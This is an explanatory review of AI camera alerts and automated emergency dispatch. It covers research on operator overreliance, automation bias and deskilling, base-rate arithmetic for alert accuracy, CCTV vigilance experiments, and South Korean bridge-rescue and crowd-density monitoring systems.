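# AI camera alerts and automated emergency dispatch: deskilling and overreliance on machine alerts

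## How machine alerts reach operators and dispatchers, and how people misjudge them

Video-analysis software sends an AI camera alert to a person who can respond when it detects a possible emergency, such as a fall on a platform, a growing crowd or a man with a gun at a school gate. Automated emergency dispatch is a looser term for software that takes over part of the work of an emergency call centre. Some of this software monitors calls and prompts the dispatcher, the person who takes emergency calls or sends ambulances, fire crews and police, and some of it answers calls itself. In both settings, people who used to look and listen for emergencies themselves now spend more of their time judging whether the software has found one.

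Research on this change repeatedly raises two concerns. Overreliance means trusting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Deskilling means that people lose a skill, or never acquire it, because a machine now does the work that built or maintained it. Underreliance, in which people stop responding to the machine even when it is right, is also a familiar problem wherever false alerts are frequent. How likely each problem is depends a good deal on what happens before an alert appears on screen.

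### From the camera to the ambulance

Before automated detection, if a man collapsed on a station platform in view of a camera, whether anyone in the control room noticed depended on where the operator, the person who watches the cameras, was looking. *CCTV & surveillance cameras*, from Transport for London (TfL), describes that arrangement, in which some cameras stay on a fixed spot, some scan an area, and specially trained operators steer others remotely. An operator with dozens of feeds had to choose which to watch, and much of the skill lay in that choice. Software can process every feed all the time, so operators largely no longer have to choose. People still decide where to put the cameras, and if a pillar blocks the view, neither the software nor the operator can see the man.

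A detection model then scores each new stretch of video, a step that no longer involves anyone in the control room. Its developers trained it on example images, say of people lying on the ground and people standing or sitting, and the score measures how closely the scene resembles the images of people on the ground. An operator would have recognised the fall from the way the man went down, and might also have known that another man had been asleep on the next bench since nine o'clock.

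The software issues an alert only if the score passes a threshold that a supplier or manager has set beforehand. Operators also have a threshold, in a sense, for when something looks odd enough to check again, and they lower it on the night of a football match. The software's threshold does not adjust to circumstances, and the operator on duty may be unable to change it.

TfL began exploring a system of this kind with the telecoms company Virgin Media O2 at Willesden Green station in 2021. It ran detection models on images from the existing cameras, and station staff could receive notifications through a dashboard on a desktop computer or iPad. With such a system, the person who used to look for events receives alerts that already label them.

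The operator's remaining job is mainly to check the alert by opening the clip, perhaps switching to the live view, and deciding whether it shows a collapse, a drunk man resting or a coat on a bench. This is harder than it sounds because the operator has not been following the scene and does not know, for example, how long a man on the platform had been swaying. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same difficulty in automated industrial plants. Operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in quickly from a monitoring role lacks that preparation and decides on minimal information.

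If the operator confirms the alert, it goes to the emergency call centre. When a bystander calls, the call-taker (or the dispatcher, where one person does both jobs) can ask whether the patient is breathing and explain how to give chest compressions. An operator several kilometres away can answer few such questions. The call-taker still has to choose a priority and a response, but from a label or an image instead of a witness's account. Responders used to set out with a caller's first-hand, though often muddled, account. They may now set out with a description that began as a category in a detection model, in which case they are the first people in the chain to see the patient directly.

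Software that analyses emergency calls follows much the same sequence as camera software. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a tool that developers built and tested on calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical dispatch centre to help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest. One model transcribed the audio into text. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, then used the text to predict whether the call concerned a cardiac arrest. Because the classifier worked from text, a sound such as gasping could affect the prediction only if the transcription preserved it. Dispatchers used to make this judgement alone, from the caller's words and any background sounds they could hear. With the tool, they still talk to the caller and make the decision, but they must also decide what to do when the prediction differs from their own impression.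 The tool gave no reasons for its predictions that dispatchers could compare with their own. Where software answers the calls, a dispatcher may join only after the software transfers the caller.

### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alerts

Sensitivity is the share of real events that a detector, human or machine, catches. Specificity is the share of non-events that it correctly does not flag. An operator deciding how seriously to take an alert needs a third figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that turn out to be real events. This depends on how rare the event is as well as on the detector.

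Suppose a camera network produces 100,000 scenes a day, of which 10 show a real emergency. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches 9 of the 10. Its specificity is 99.9%, so it wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,990 scenes, which makes about 100 false alerts. The operator receives about 109 alerts, and 9 of them are real: a positive predictive value of roughly 8%. In general, if *p* is the share of scenes that show an emergency (the base rate),

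positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

When *p* is one in 10,000, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. For half of the alerts to be real at the same sensitivity, the false-alert rate would have to fall by a factor of about 11, to 0.009%.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. This detector classifies 99.9% of scenes correctly, but one that never produced an alert would score 99.99%. Test results can also mislead if emergencies are more common in the test than in ordinary use. If 1,000 of the 100,000 scenes were emergencies, the same detector would give 900 true alerts and 99 false ones, so about 90% of its alerts would be real. A demonstration in which actors stage many falls is therefore weak evidence of what share of alerts will be real on an ordinary night.

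Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, described the problem well before current AI. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that warnings of rare dangers often have a low positive predictive value, even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict, so operators often respond slowly or not at all. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) likewise argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that because car collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of alarms will come before a real one, even with a good sensor.

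Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The middle row below shows the detector from the example. The other rows are invented, but the errors generally change in the directions shown.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Non-events flagged | Emergencies missed per day | False alerts per day | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 4 | 10 | 38% |
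| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 1 | 100 | 8% |
| Low | 99% | 1% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1% |

If each check takes thirty seconds, the control room spends eight minutes a day checking alerts at the high threshold, just under an hour at the middle one, and more than eight hours at the low one, which is a full shift for one person. Designers of safety-critical alarms usually favour low thresholds because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* argues that designers do not always recognise that frequent false alarms teach people to ignore the system, the "cry-wolf effect". Even a sensitivity of 99% is worth little if nobody opens the alerts. The paper also cites Sorkin and Woods (1985), who found that a person and a detector together may outperform the person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

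The operator's check is a second detector with its own error rates. If the operator confirms 95% of the real alerts and rejects 90% of the false ones, about 8.5 of the 9 real alerts and 10 of the 100 false ones reach the emergency call centre. The check raises the share of real alerts reaching the centre from 8% to 46%, but one more emergency is missed every couple of days. This calculation assumes that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, which is optimistic because the blurred image behind a wrong alert may well mislead the operator too.

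### Wrong alerts that people follow, right ones that they ignore

Both of the operator's percentages can fall. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, lowers the share of false alerts that the operator rejects. An operator who sees the word "weapon" over a picture of a boy with an umbrella and calls the police makes what researchers call a commission error. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* uses the term "omission error" for a failure to act because the automation gave no alert. For example, a woman lies on the ground between two parked cars, no alert appears, and the operator does not look at the feed, although it is on a screen. In the worked example, the detector missed the tenth emergency, so only a person who is still watching can find it.

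Underreliance lowers the share of real alerts that the operator confirms. For example, after forty alerts about cleaners bending down, an operator might close an alert about a heart attack without reading it.

Bainbridge gave the classic account of why the arrangement itself produces such failures, writing about process industries with some examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the rest, including monitoring the machine that replaced them. But laboratory work on vigilance had shown that people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Later experiments examined this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in camera operators' work. The designer therefore adds an automatic alarm, and Bainbridge asked who would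 notice when the alarm was not working properly. An operator will not monitor a system effectively after it has run acceptably for a long time. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge also argued that managers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If human judgement was inadequate for the job, it is unclear on what basis the operator should overrule the computer. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That is too strong in one respect for camera operators, because a person can often tell an umbrella from a rifle in a clear still image, even if no person could have scanned 100,000 scenes to find it. Her argument applies with more force to a dispatcher who receives a prediction of cardiac arrest, without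 an explanation, for a call that sounds like a faint.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people and automation go wrong together, calling overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They wrote that disuse commonly results from false alarms, often because whoever set the trade-off between false alarms and missed events had not considered the base rate, the mistake shown in the arithmetic above. They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a function without regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. The term is useful because it assigns part of the responsibility for misuse and disuse to people who are not in the control room when the alert arrives.

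Automation complacency means checking a usually reliable machine too little to notice its failures. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) traces the first empirical evidence for it to an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues with a simple flight simulation. Participants who monitored the engine instruments themselves detected over 70% of the faults. When automation did the monitoring while they steered and managed fuel by hand, they caught far fewer of its failures. The drop did not appear when supervising the automation was their only task, but control room operators rarely have only one task. This suggests that complacency depends more on how people divide their attention among competing tasks than on laziness or a belief that the machine is infallible.

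Parasuraman and Manzey built on that idea in a 2010 review. They treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping forms of the same problem, in which people's attention shifts away from the raw evidence once a machine provides a verdict. They found both in novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

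Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had twelve volunteers supervise a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and approve or reject its actions. Decisions came 8 to 92 seconds apart. When the interval was long, participants explored the display less with their eyes before the decision and reacted more slowly. Twelve volunteers with an average age of 28 provide limited evidence about professionals. Real emergencies on a camera network can be hours apart, which suggests that the experiment, if anything, understates the effect.

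The older studies used simpler automation, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation bias persists with current AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. Their *International AI Safety Report* is a synthesis of research to which over 100 experts contributed. Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. The first finding is relevant to dashboards where confirming an alert takes one click but dismissing it requires a form. Bengio and colleagues add that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the outcome, so an annotation study can't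 provide a figure for control rooms.

A wrong decision does not always show misplaced trust. An operator who dismissed all 109 alerts in the example would be right about 92% of the time but would miss all nine emergencies that the detector caught. How much trust an alert deserves depends on what the person does next. An 8% chance that someone has collapsed justifies thirty seconds of looking, and probably a call to a colleague on the platform, but an 8% chance of a gun does not justify telling armed officers that there is one. It is therefore hard to judge overreliance from a single incident without knowing how often the system had been right before and what the operator knew about that record.

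### When the skill itself goes

Overreliance is a way of treating a particular output, and it can disappear overnight if a manager changes the interface or the operator has just seen the system fail badly. Deskilling is a loss of the ability to work without the machine, so detecting it requires switching the machine off and testing the operator. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* treats over-reliance as a precursor to deskilling, which is plausible, but either can occur without the other. A fully skilled operator may miss a fall because the phone rang and no alert appeared. The usual remedy for overreliance is to match operators' trust to the detector's accuracy, but this does not protect their skill, because an operator with well-calibrated trust in an excellent detector will still get less practice at finding falls.

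Bainbridge's paper explains how deskilling happens. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only through use and feedback about whether it worked. This applies well to camera operators and dispatchers. An operator learns what the moments before a fight look like by watching many evenings on which nothing happened, and a dispatcher learns to get an address out of a panicking caller by doing it. Both jobs already provide little feedback. For example, an operator who wrongly dismisses an alert may never hear what happened to the person on camera. Bainbridge also says that an experienced operator who has only monitored for long enough may become an inexperienced one, but her point is about hand skills and applies poorly to camera work, where there is no process to steer.

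In medicine, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* divides the concept further, using three terms from Berzin and Topol. Deskilling is the erosion of a skill someone already has, never-skilling is the failure to develop a skill because AI does the work that would have taught it, and mis-skilling is learning a distorted version of a skill from wrong AI output. The broader definition of deskilling used here includes never-skilling, which may be the more serious problem for control rooms and call centres that hire people after the software arrives. Mis-skilling could plausibly happen there too, because someone who sees a hundred false alerts for every nine real ones mostly practises closing alerts quickly.

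Deskilling also has an older, sociological sense. *Upskilling, reskilling and deskilling when using welfare technologies*, a study of care for older people in Sweden, defines it as the erosion or displacement of previously valued skills and connects it with Harry Braverman's critique of work under capitalism. In this sense, a job can stop requiring skills that the worker still has, at least for a time. Bainbridge noticed this in the plants of her day, where workers whose jobs had shrunk to monitoring insisted on high pay as the last symbol of a status that the work no longer supported. She also reported a concern that the automated systems then in use relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Researchers have directly measured such a loss mainly in clinicians, and there is much less evidence for dispatchers.

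## Experiments with camera operators, with and without automated detection

The benefit of a detector depends on how much people catch without it. In a 1973 experiment, Tickner and Poulton asked people to watch feeds from cameras in a prison and report suspicious events. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) reports that participants detected 83% of the events with four monitors, 84% with nine and 64% with sixteen.

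A manager might still prefer sixteen feeds. If events are equally likely on every camera, an operator who catches 64% of them across sixteen feeds finds more in total than one who catches 84% across nine, because 16 × 0.64 is about 10 and 9 × 0.84 is about 7.6. But the person in any one picture is worse off, because their chance of being noticed drops from 84% to 64%.

Stainer and colleagues cite a survey of eleven real control rooms in which each operator had between 27 and 520 cameras, with up to 175 feeds on display at once. *Human Factors of CCTV*, a literature review, notes that most publications mention a maximum of sixteen images and that some research reports a substantial drop in detection above 100 cameras per operator. It adds that the manageable number depends on the complexity of the task, and that there is too little evidence to generalise.

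*Remote monitoring of motorways using closed-circuit television*, by Tickner and Poulton, describes a second experiment, which shows how much detection depends on the task. Twelve police officers and 84 civilians watched one or three films of traffic on the M1 and looked for vehicles parked on the hard shoulder. They reported over 75% of incidents within 440 yards of the camera but under 45% of those at 660 yards or more. Looking at each film for longer helps people detect distant vehicles but delays their reports of nearby ones on other films. *See no evil*, by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, reports a similar result from a 2017 experiment, in which people detected less when there was more visual information, whether it came from one scene or several.

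### How working operators watch

Working operators can choose which screens to watch, whereas laboratory participants usually have to watch every screen they are given. Stainer and colleagues recorded the eye movements of two operators in the Tayside Police control room in Scotland. About 100 cameras fed a wall of 47 monitors, and each operator also had a spot monitor, a desk screen showing one chosen camera. In 15-minute recordings from a morning, an afternoon and a night shift, both operators spent more than 90% of their viewing time on the spot monitor. One never looked at the wall in two of the three recordings.

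The operators were therefore choosing what to watch by where they expected trouble. They watched nightclubs closely at night and seldom in mid-morning. Two people and 90 minutes of recordings can't establish how operators in general work, particularly since one of the two had trained the other. But if the pattern is common, most feeds in a large control room go unwatched most of the time, and detection software has the most to add on those feeds.

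Stainer and colleagues cite research in which untrained observers predicted whether a single video would turn violent as well as trained operators did. Some of an operator's expertise may therefore lie in choosing which camera to watch, a skill that could be at risk because alerts take over that part of the job. Operators probably have other expertise too. Hodgetts and colleagues review other work in which experienced operators took in scenes more efficiently than untrained people, and agreed more with one another about where to look when something ambiguous happened.

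### Ninety minutes of watching

*Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015) is the most relevant experiment on the vigilance decrement. The researchers asked 42 full-time camera operators to watch a 90-minute video and report four types of target behaviour. As a group, the operators showed no decline. The researchers then tested 31 novices and divided the operators into generalists and specialists by the type of surveillance they did at work.

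Although overall performance did not decline over time, generalists and novices got worse, while specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved. The 73 participants detected half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms.

The experiment shows that a rule such as "rest everyone after thirty minutes" would fit some operators much better than others. It doesn't show that specialist work protects people against the decrement, because nobody assigned the operators to their jobs at random. People who concentrate well may be the ones who get specialist posts or stay in them. The footage came from asset protection in heavy industry, so some participants may also have known better what to look for.

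Donald and Donald (2014), in *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, studied 73 people on the same kind of task, again 42 operators and 31 novices. Most disengaged from the video at times and then re-engaged. Almost a quarter disengaged during the first half hour, but a third showed no sign of disengaging in the whole 90 minutes. Disengagement was correlated with lower detection, but people may have lost interest because they were finding little.

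Psychologists disagree about why attention fades. Some think sustained concentration uses up a limited mental resource. Others think tired people can still do the task but become less inclined to, and save their effort for something more worthwhile, an explanation Hodgetts and colleagues also discuss. If operators run out of capacity, they need rest or fewer screens, but if they stop seeing the point of looking, giving them something to find might help.

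### Prompts to keep looking

Airport baggage screening already uses this idea. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener can't know in advance whether the weapon is real. Donald adapted the method to video in *Optimal characteristics of inserted graphic objects in stimulating CCTV operator vigilance*. The inserted graphics were meant to keep people visually engaged with the footage so that they would notice more of the real events.

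*CCTV*, a paper in *Security Journal*, reports a test of inserts in a 90-minute video from an industrial plant, with 73 participants. One group saw generic inserts, another saw inserts close in meaning to the target behaviours, and a control group saw none. There were hints that the inserts helped alertness, but the effect was not statistically significant. With about 24 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, so it is weak evidence either way.

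The paper attributes the result to differences between camera work and baggage screening. One obvious difference is that a screener has to pass or stop every bag, so a test weapon fits into a decision the screener is already making. A camera operator has no such regular decision to make, and an insert may draw attention to the wrong part of the picture. Donald's thesis described that risk for inserts unrelated to the real targets.

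The result also matters for the baseline, because many of the participants who produced the 50% detection figure seem to have watched video with inserts in it. Donald's thesis covers the inserts and the vigilance measurements in a single project with one 90-minute task, and the number of participants matches. The figure for people without inserts may differ a little, but probably not by much if the inserts had so weak an effect.

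Scantracker, by contrast, tracks the operator's gaze. It prompts operators when they have neglected a camera, when they have watched one camera for too long, and when their eye movements suggest fading vigilance. None of these prompts signals a possible emergency, because the system does not analyze what is happening in the video.

*Gaze-aware support for security surveillance* (Marois, Lafond and Tremblay, 2026) summarises an earlier test in a simulated control room. Participants watched for scripted fires, fights and other incidents, and could display six of the eight camera feeds at a time. Those with Scantracker scanned the feeds more efficiently than a control group but detected no more incidents.

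Prompting operators to look at a neglected camera may not improve detection, because people can look straight at something and fail to see it. Hodgetts and colleagues illustrate this effect, called inattentional blindness, with the Fathers 4 Justice campaigners, who evaded security at London landmarks while dressed as superheroes. A prompt can also direct an operator to a camera when nothing is happening there. A similar tool, EyeFrame, did improve results in a simulated search-and-rescue task where people supervised up to ten semi-autonomous agents. Marois and colleagues report that it helped most when there were more than six. Reminders may work better for neglected agents than for neglected cameras because an unsupervised agent usually needs the operator to do something.

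In 2026, Marois and colleagues published the first field study of Scantracker, conducted in the operations centre of Quebec City Airport, where a video wall showed feeds from 60 cameras. Ten operators took part, and their shifts determined which four used the tool and which six did not. The four wore a mixed-reality headset that displayed flashing yellow chevrons around a neglected camera, or an image of a clipboard and a cup of coffee when it was time for a short rest. After sessions of about an hour, the researchers asked about workload and usefulness. They could not interfere with live security work and did not set out to measure detection.

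Workload was low in both groups, with no convincing difference between them. Operators rated the usefulness of the neglected-camera prompt at 4.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.0 in an earlier laboratory study, and rated the other two prompts even lower. One operator accounted for five of the 13 sessions with the tool, so these averages are weak evidence about operators elsewhere.

The comments are more informative. One operator said that the prompts helped them remember the cameras during clerical work. Another concentrated less on the clerical work because they were always waiting for the next prompt, and one found it disruptive to receive prompts about other cameras while already watching some. Once or twice, the headset mistook typing for a command and switched off the neglected-camera prompts. This is a small example of Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm stops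 working. An operator who relied on the prompts would have been worse off than one who had never had them.

Scantracker also treats uneven attention as a fault, which is somewhat at odds with what Stainer and colleagues saw in Tayside. Experienced operators may have good reason to ignore a car park at midnight. But Marois and colleagues cite simulation research in which spreading attention evenly increased the chance of detecting incidents, so the experienced operators' habit is not necessarily best. They also suggest that a future version of the tool could give priority to more important cameras.

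### Sharing the work with a detector

Software that detects events itself changes the task more fundamentally. For *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013) built a simulated system that helped people detect and track targets and gave them different levels of information about its confidence. They measured how much people relied on the system, how well they did a secondary task and how demanding they found the work. When the confidence information was reliable, workload fell significantly and people had more spare mental capacity.

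This could be useful in a case like the earlier worked example. Suppose the detector marked 20 of its 109 daily alerts as high-confidence, and 8 of the 9 genuine alerts were among them. An operator who started with those 20 would find that 40% were genuine, compared with only one of the other 89. Checking the 89 would take about 45 minutes at thirty seconds each. On a busy night the operator will be strongly tempted to skip them, and doing so would leave the person in the one remaining genuine alert lying on the platform.

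These findings depend on the detector's confidence figure being reliable. If the detector is as confident when it mistakes an umbrella for a rifle as when it identifies a real rifle, showing the figure makes its mistakes more persuasive. A lower workload also doesn't show that operators are detecting more, because an operator who had stopped checking the software would also find the work easier and do well on a secondary task. Earlier experiments on complacency give reason to worry about this pattern.

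A more recent experiment used a working detector. Ameen, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Security Systems*, recruited 30 students and local residents and randomly assigned half to surveillance training and half to no training. Everyone watched a 20-minute video of a crowd and pointed out abnormal behaviour. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with a detection model marking suspected incidents.

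| Average change with AI assistance | Untrained group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 14.5 more | 18.3 more |
| Mistakes | 8.6 more | no significant change |
| Response time | 1.8 seconds faster | 1.1 seconds faster |
| Trust in the system, out of 100 | 15.7 points higher | no significant change |

The untrained group's results look like overreliance. They made more mistakes even as their trust increased and their confidence in their own decisions rose by 22 points out of 100. Trained people gained at least as much from the software without a significant increase in mistakes. Training also helped more than the software did. By the averages Ameen and colleagues report, trained people without AI found about 11 more incidents than untrained people with it and made about 21 fewer mistakes.

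The size of the software's benefit is much less certain. The assisted session always came last, and the participants apparently watched the same video in both sessions, so some of the improvement may come from practice or memory. Practice and memory do not as easily explain why the untrained group made more mistakes the second time. The participants were also students, not operators, and the effects of a short course on them are limited evidence about people with years in the job.

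The paper does not report how many incidents the detector missed, so it can't show whether people still caught those. That measurement is crucial for assessing complacency, because a rise in total detections can hide a drop in what people notice on their own. Suppose there are 100 incidents, of which unaided people find 50. A detector flags 90 of them, and people working with it confirm 85 of the 90 but notice only one of the ten it missed. The total rises from 50 to 86, but unaided people might have found five of those ten. To detect this drop, an experimenter has to score flagged and unflagged incidents separately and compare both with what unaided people find in the same footage.

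### Months in which nothing happens

Incidents were far more frequent in all these experiments than in ordinary work. The differences between groups in the Ameen experiment imply that the video contained at least 44 incidents, or more than two a minute. Marois and colleagues cite an estimate that an operator in a local police station might meet one critical incident every four days. Hodgetts and colleagues mention a study of a control room with 11 cameras in which nobody detected an incident in three weeks, though some may have gone unnoticed.

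The difference probably makes laboratory detection rates too high. Researchers have found that people detect rare targets less often than common ones, in both basic visual search and airport X-ray screening. Participants in an experiment also know that something will happen during the session. They don't have the crosswords and newspapers that operators use to cope with monotony, and they aren't on the last of four consecutive 12-hour night shifts, a pattern that Hodgetts and colleagues report from real control rooms.

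Hodgetts and colleagues favour simulations because researchers can stage an explosion and control exactly when and where it happens, which they could not do with actors in a street. But explosions are so rare that a simulation reproducing their true rate would have to run for years before participants saw one.

Field trials would be more realistic, but they take a long time. By the usual statistical conventions, distinguishing a detection rate of 50% from one of 60% would require about 390 incidents in each condition. At one incident every four days, one operator would have to work for more than four years with the detector and another four without it. Researchers could divide the work among many operators, but they would still need an independent way to learn about the incidents that everyone missed.

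Operators' trust in the machine also develops over time. After a year, it depends on hundreds of closed alerts and perhaps one memorable failure, neither of which fits into a 20-minute session. These studies were even further from measuring deskilling. Ameen and colleagues saw each participant three times over 18 days, and the airport operators had used Scantracker for at most five sessions. A test of deskilling would need to switch off the alerts for operators who had worked with them for a year or more, then compare their detection with their own earlier scores or with that of colleagues who had never had the software.

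## South Korean camera centres that alert rescuers before anyone calls

Software has monitored Seoul's Han River bridges for people in danger since 2021, far longer than any of the experiments with operators lasted. A second system in the city estimates crowd density, and control rooms across South Korea use similar software because they have many more cameras than their operators can watch. In all three cases, a camera alert can replace an emergency call. The published results are limited, and most come from the agencies that run the systems.

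### People in danger on the bridges

The Seoul fire service and the Seoul Institute of Technology began developing the bridge system in April 2020. Bahk (2021), in *Seoul City uses AI tech to prevent suicide attempts*, reports that the training data included camera recordings, rescue teams' dispatch records and conversations from suicide hotlines. The software looks for patterns such as a person wandering around one part of a bridge for several minutes. An AFP report published by CTV News says the other triggers include entering an area the system treats as unsafe and picking up one of the bridges' suicide-prevention phones.

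Four water rescue brigades used to watch the cameras separately, using their own rescuers. Lim's *Preventing Extreme Attempts on Han River Bridges* describes how the fire service replaced this with one control centre, staffed around the clock by dedicated operators. When the software detects unusual behaviour, it puts that camera's footage on an operator's monitor. If the operator confirms the danger, the centre alerts the nearest brigade, whose crew can see the location and footage on a portable terminal. In some press accounts, the software alerts the rescue teams directly. Lim's account follows the fire service's announcement, so it is probably more accurate.

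Euronews (2021) describes a researcher pretending to be in danger to show how hard it can be for human surveillance teams to tell when someone is. An operator who is unsure can reasonably send a crew anyway, because a mistake means that rescuers approach someone who was only looking at the river.

Kim Jun-young, who runs the centre, told AFP that the rescue rate had risen from 56% in 2012 to more than 99%. Most of that rise came before the software was introduced. According to Bahk, 96.63% of the people who attempted suicide on the bridges in the preceding five years survived or stopped in time, with the help of measures such as a fence that senses when someone grips the guardrail.

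Asia Economy's *Over 1,000 Extreme Attempts Recorded Last Year* reports that the fire service was sent to 504 suicide attempts on the bridges in 2019, 474 in 2020, 626 in 2021, 1,000 in 2022 and 1,035 in 2023. Kim said that the cameras identified more than 1,200 incidents in 2025 and that rescuers could not save about eight people. Some of the increase probably reflects more suicide attempts, since the national suicide rate in 2024 was the highest since 2011. But software that reacts to lingering will also send rescuers to people who would have walked home, and the statistics may count each of them as a rescue.

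The rescue rate could have risen to 99% without the software saving anyone. Suppose that 500 people a year attempted suicide before the software arrived and 3.37% of them died, which makes about 17 deaths. If the count then rose to 1,200 only because rescuers were also reaching people who would have survived anyway, the same 17 deaths would give a rescue rate of 98.6%, up from 96.6%.

Eight deaths is still about half of 17, and earlier alerts may be part of the reason. But the number of cameras also grew, from 572 to nearly 900, and the city put up safety railings on some bridges. Asia Economy's *Raising Railings and Adding Wire Fences to Prevent Jumping* reports that only 14 of 20 bridges had cameras in early 2024, and it is unclear whether the eight include anyone who was not caught on camera. The incident count can also mislead. Kim described a young man whom rescuers reached after an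 alert, which would presumably be counted as a success, but he returned later that day and made another attempt that they could not prevent.

There is better evidence that the cameras have partly replaced callers. Dispatches doubled between 2019 and 2023, while consultations over the bridges' counselling phones fell from 633 to 368 a year. Rescuers may be reaching people before they pick up one of these phones, although people may also be using their own phones more.

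Because software that looks for lingering will tend to miss people who don't linger, the city is adding sound sensors on Banpo Bridge. Lee (2026), in *Eyes above the water*, puts the cost of the two-year project at 2.8 billion won. 조, in *서울시, 한강에 '생명안전망 '구축...피지컬 AI로 위기 상황 파악*, reports for the news agency Newspim that 24 sensors will detect screams, splashes and impacts from November 2026. The system will immediately send what it detects to the fire service, the camera centre and drones. The drones can find a person with thermal cameras and drop a flotation tube before the rescue boat arrives.

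Rescuers would then no longer have to wait for an operator's confirmation, although the city says the software is meant to support the judgement of operators and rescuers. The change makes sense for this type of alert because a delay for checking does more harm than an unnecessary drone flight. A fire service official told Bahk that survival drops below 50% once a person is in the water.

### Crowd density after Itaewon

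In October 2022, a crowd crush in a narrow alley in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul, killed 159 people. The city planned to start its crowd-density system on 27 October 2023, in time for Halloween. Kurrant's *Seoul to Launch Advanced Crowd-Detection System* (2023) describes cameras that can distinguish people and a connected server that estimates crowd density and notifies several local agencies when it detects a large crowd. The city planned to have 909 cameras in 71 places by the end of 2023.

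The software sends the notification, and people check afterwards. In Yongsan, the district that includes Itaewon, city, fire and police staff can open the live picture in an emergency, according to Asia Economy's *Real-time Monitoring of High-Density Crowds in Busy Districts like Yongsan-gu Itaewon*. The district combines the camera images with data from mobile phone masts in nine busy areas. Another district, Seongdong, also informs the crowd, using electronic boards at station entrances and in alleys to direct pedestrians along other routes, according to Asia Economy's *Seongdong-gu Introduces Smart Crowd Management System for Year-End and New Year Period*.

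The main public test was a drill with about 150 volunteers before the first anniversary of the crush, reported in SCMP's *South Korea Halloween crush*. A drill can show that a notification arrives and that police know how to respond, but it provides little evidence of how often the system will give a warning on ordinary Saturdays. There seems to be no published count of its alerts or of the agencies' responses.

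That count would be harder to interpret than one for falls. A density alert can be accurate and still require no action, because some streets are packed every weekend without anyone getting hurt. Someone has to decide when a dense crowd has become dangerous and have officers nearby to thin it out. SCMP's report describes a disaster that people blamed on a lack of preparation, which an alert can't make up for.

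### Hundreds of cameras for each operator

The bridge centre is a specialised version of the integrated camera control centres that most South Korean municipalities have. Chung (2017) recounts in *A Study on the Policy Advice of Integrated CCTV Control Center* that the government recommended in 2011 that local authorities set up these centres. A government fact sheet, Smart City Korea's *지능형 선별 관제 시스템* (2023), gives 50 cameras as the appropriate number for one operator, but actual numbers are far higher.

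| | Cameras | Cameras per operator | Multiple of the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal cameras nationwide, 2024 | 650,000 | 477 | about 10 |
| Nonsan | 3,120 | about 620 | about 12 |
| Seoul, end of 2025 | 120,000 | 1,200 | 24 |

The national figures come from VietNamNet's *Hệ thống AI giám sát của Hàn Quốc tìm người mất tích*, which reports about 440,000 cameras in 2020. The Seoul figures come from Kyunghyang Shinmun's *서울시, 상황·맥락 읽는 AI로 CCTV 고도화한다*.

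OhmyNews' *CCTV 3120대에 관제요원 20명... 김형준 "제대로 감시할 수 있나* reports figures from a city council audit in Nonsan, where 20 operators monitor 3,120 cameras in four teams, so about five are on duty at a time. A councillor asked how anyone could properly watch that many cameras, and the official responsible conceded that relying on people had its limits. He said operators use their experience to scan the feeds and concentrate on one when something looks unusual. Only about 190 of the cameras had detection software. The official said that, from what he had seen in other municipalities, the software made errors early on but improved operators' working conditions once it had stabilised.

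Selective monitoring is the usual way to cover the gap. Software analyses the feeds and shows operators only those in which it detects something relevant, which may be any person or movement, or a particular event. In Seoul's Gangdong district, it looks for smoke and for people collapsing or wandering, according to Asia Economy's *Gangdong-gu Builds a Smart and Safe City with AI CCTV*. Smart City Korea promises that the same staff can cover more cameras this way. The Interior Ministry wants municipal monitoring to reach this level by 2027, according to Asia Economy's *Seodaemun-gu Advances CCTV Monitoring System to Intelligent Level*.

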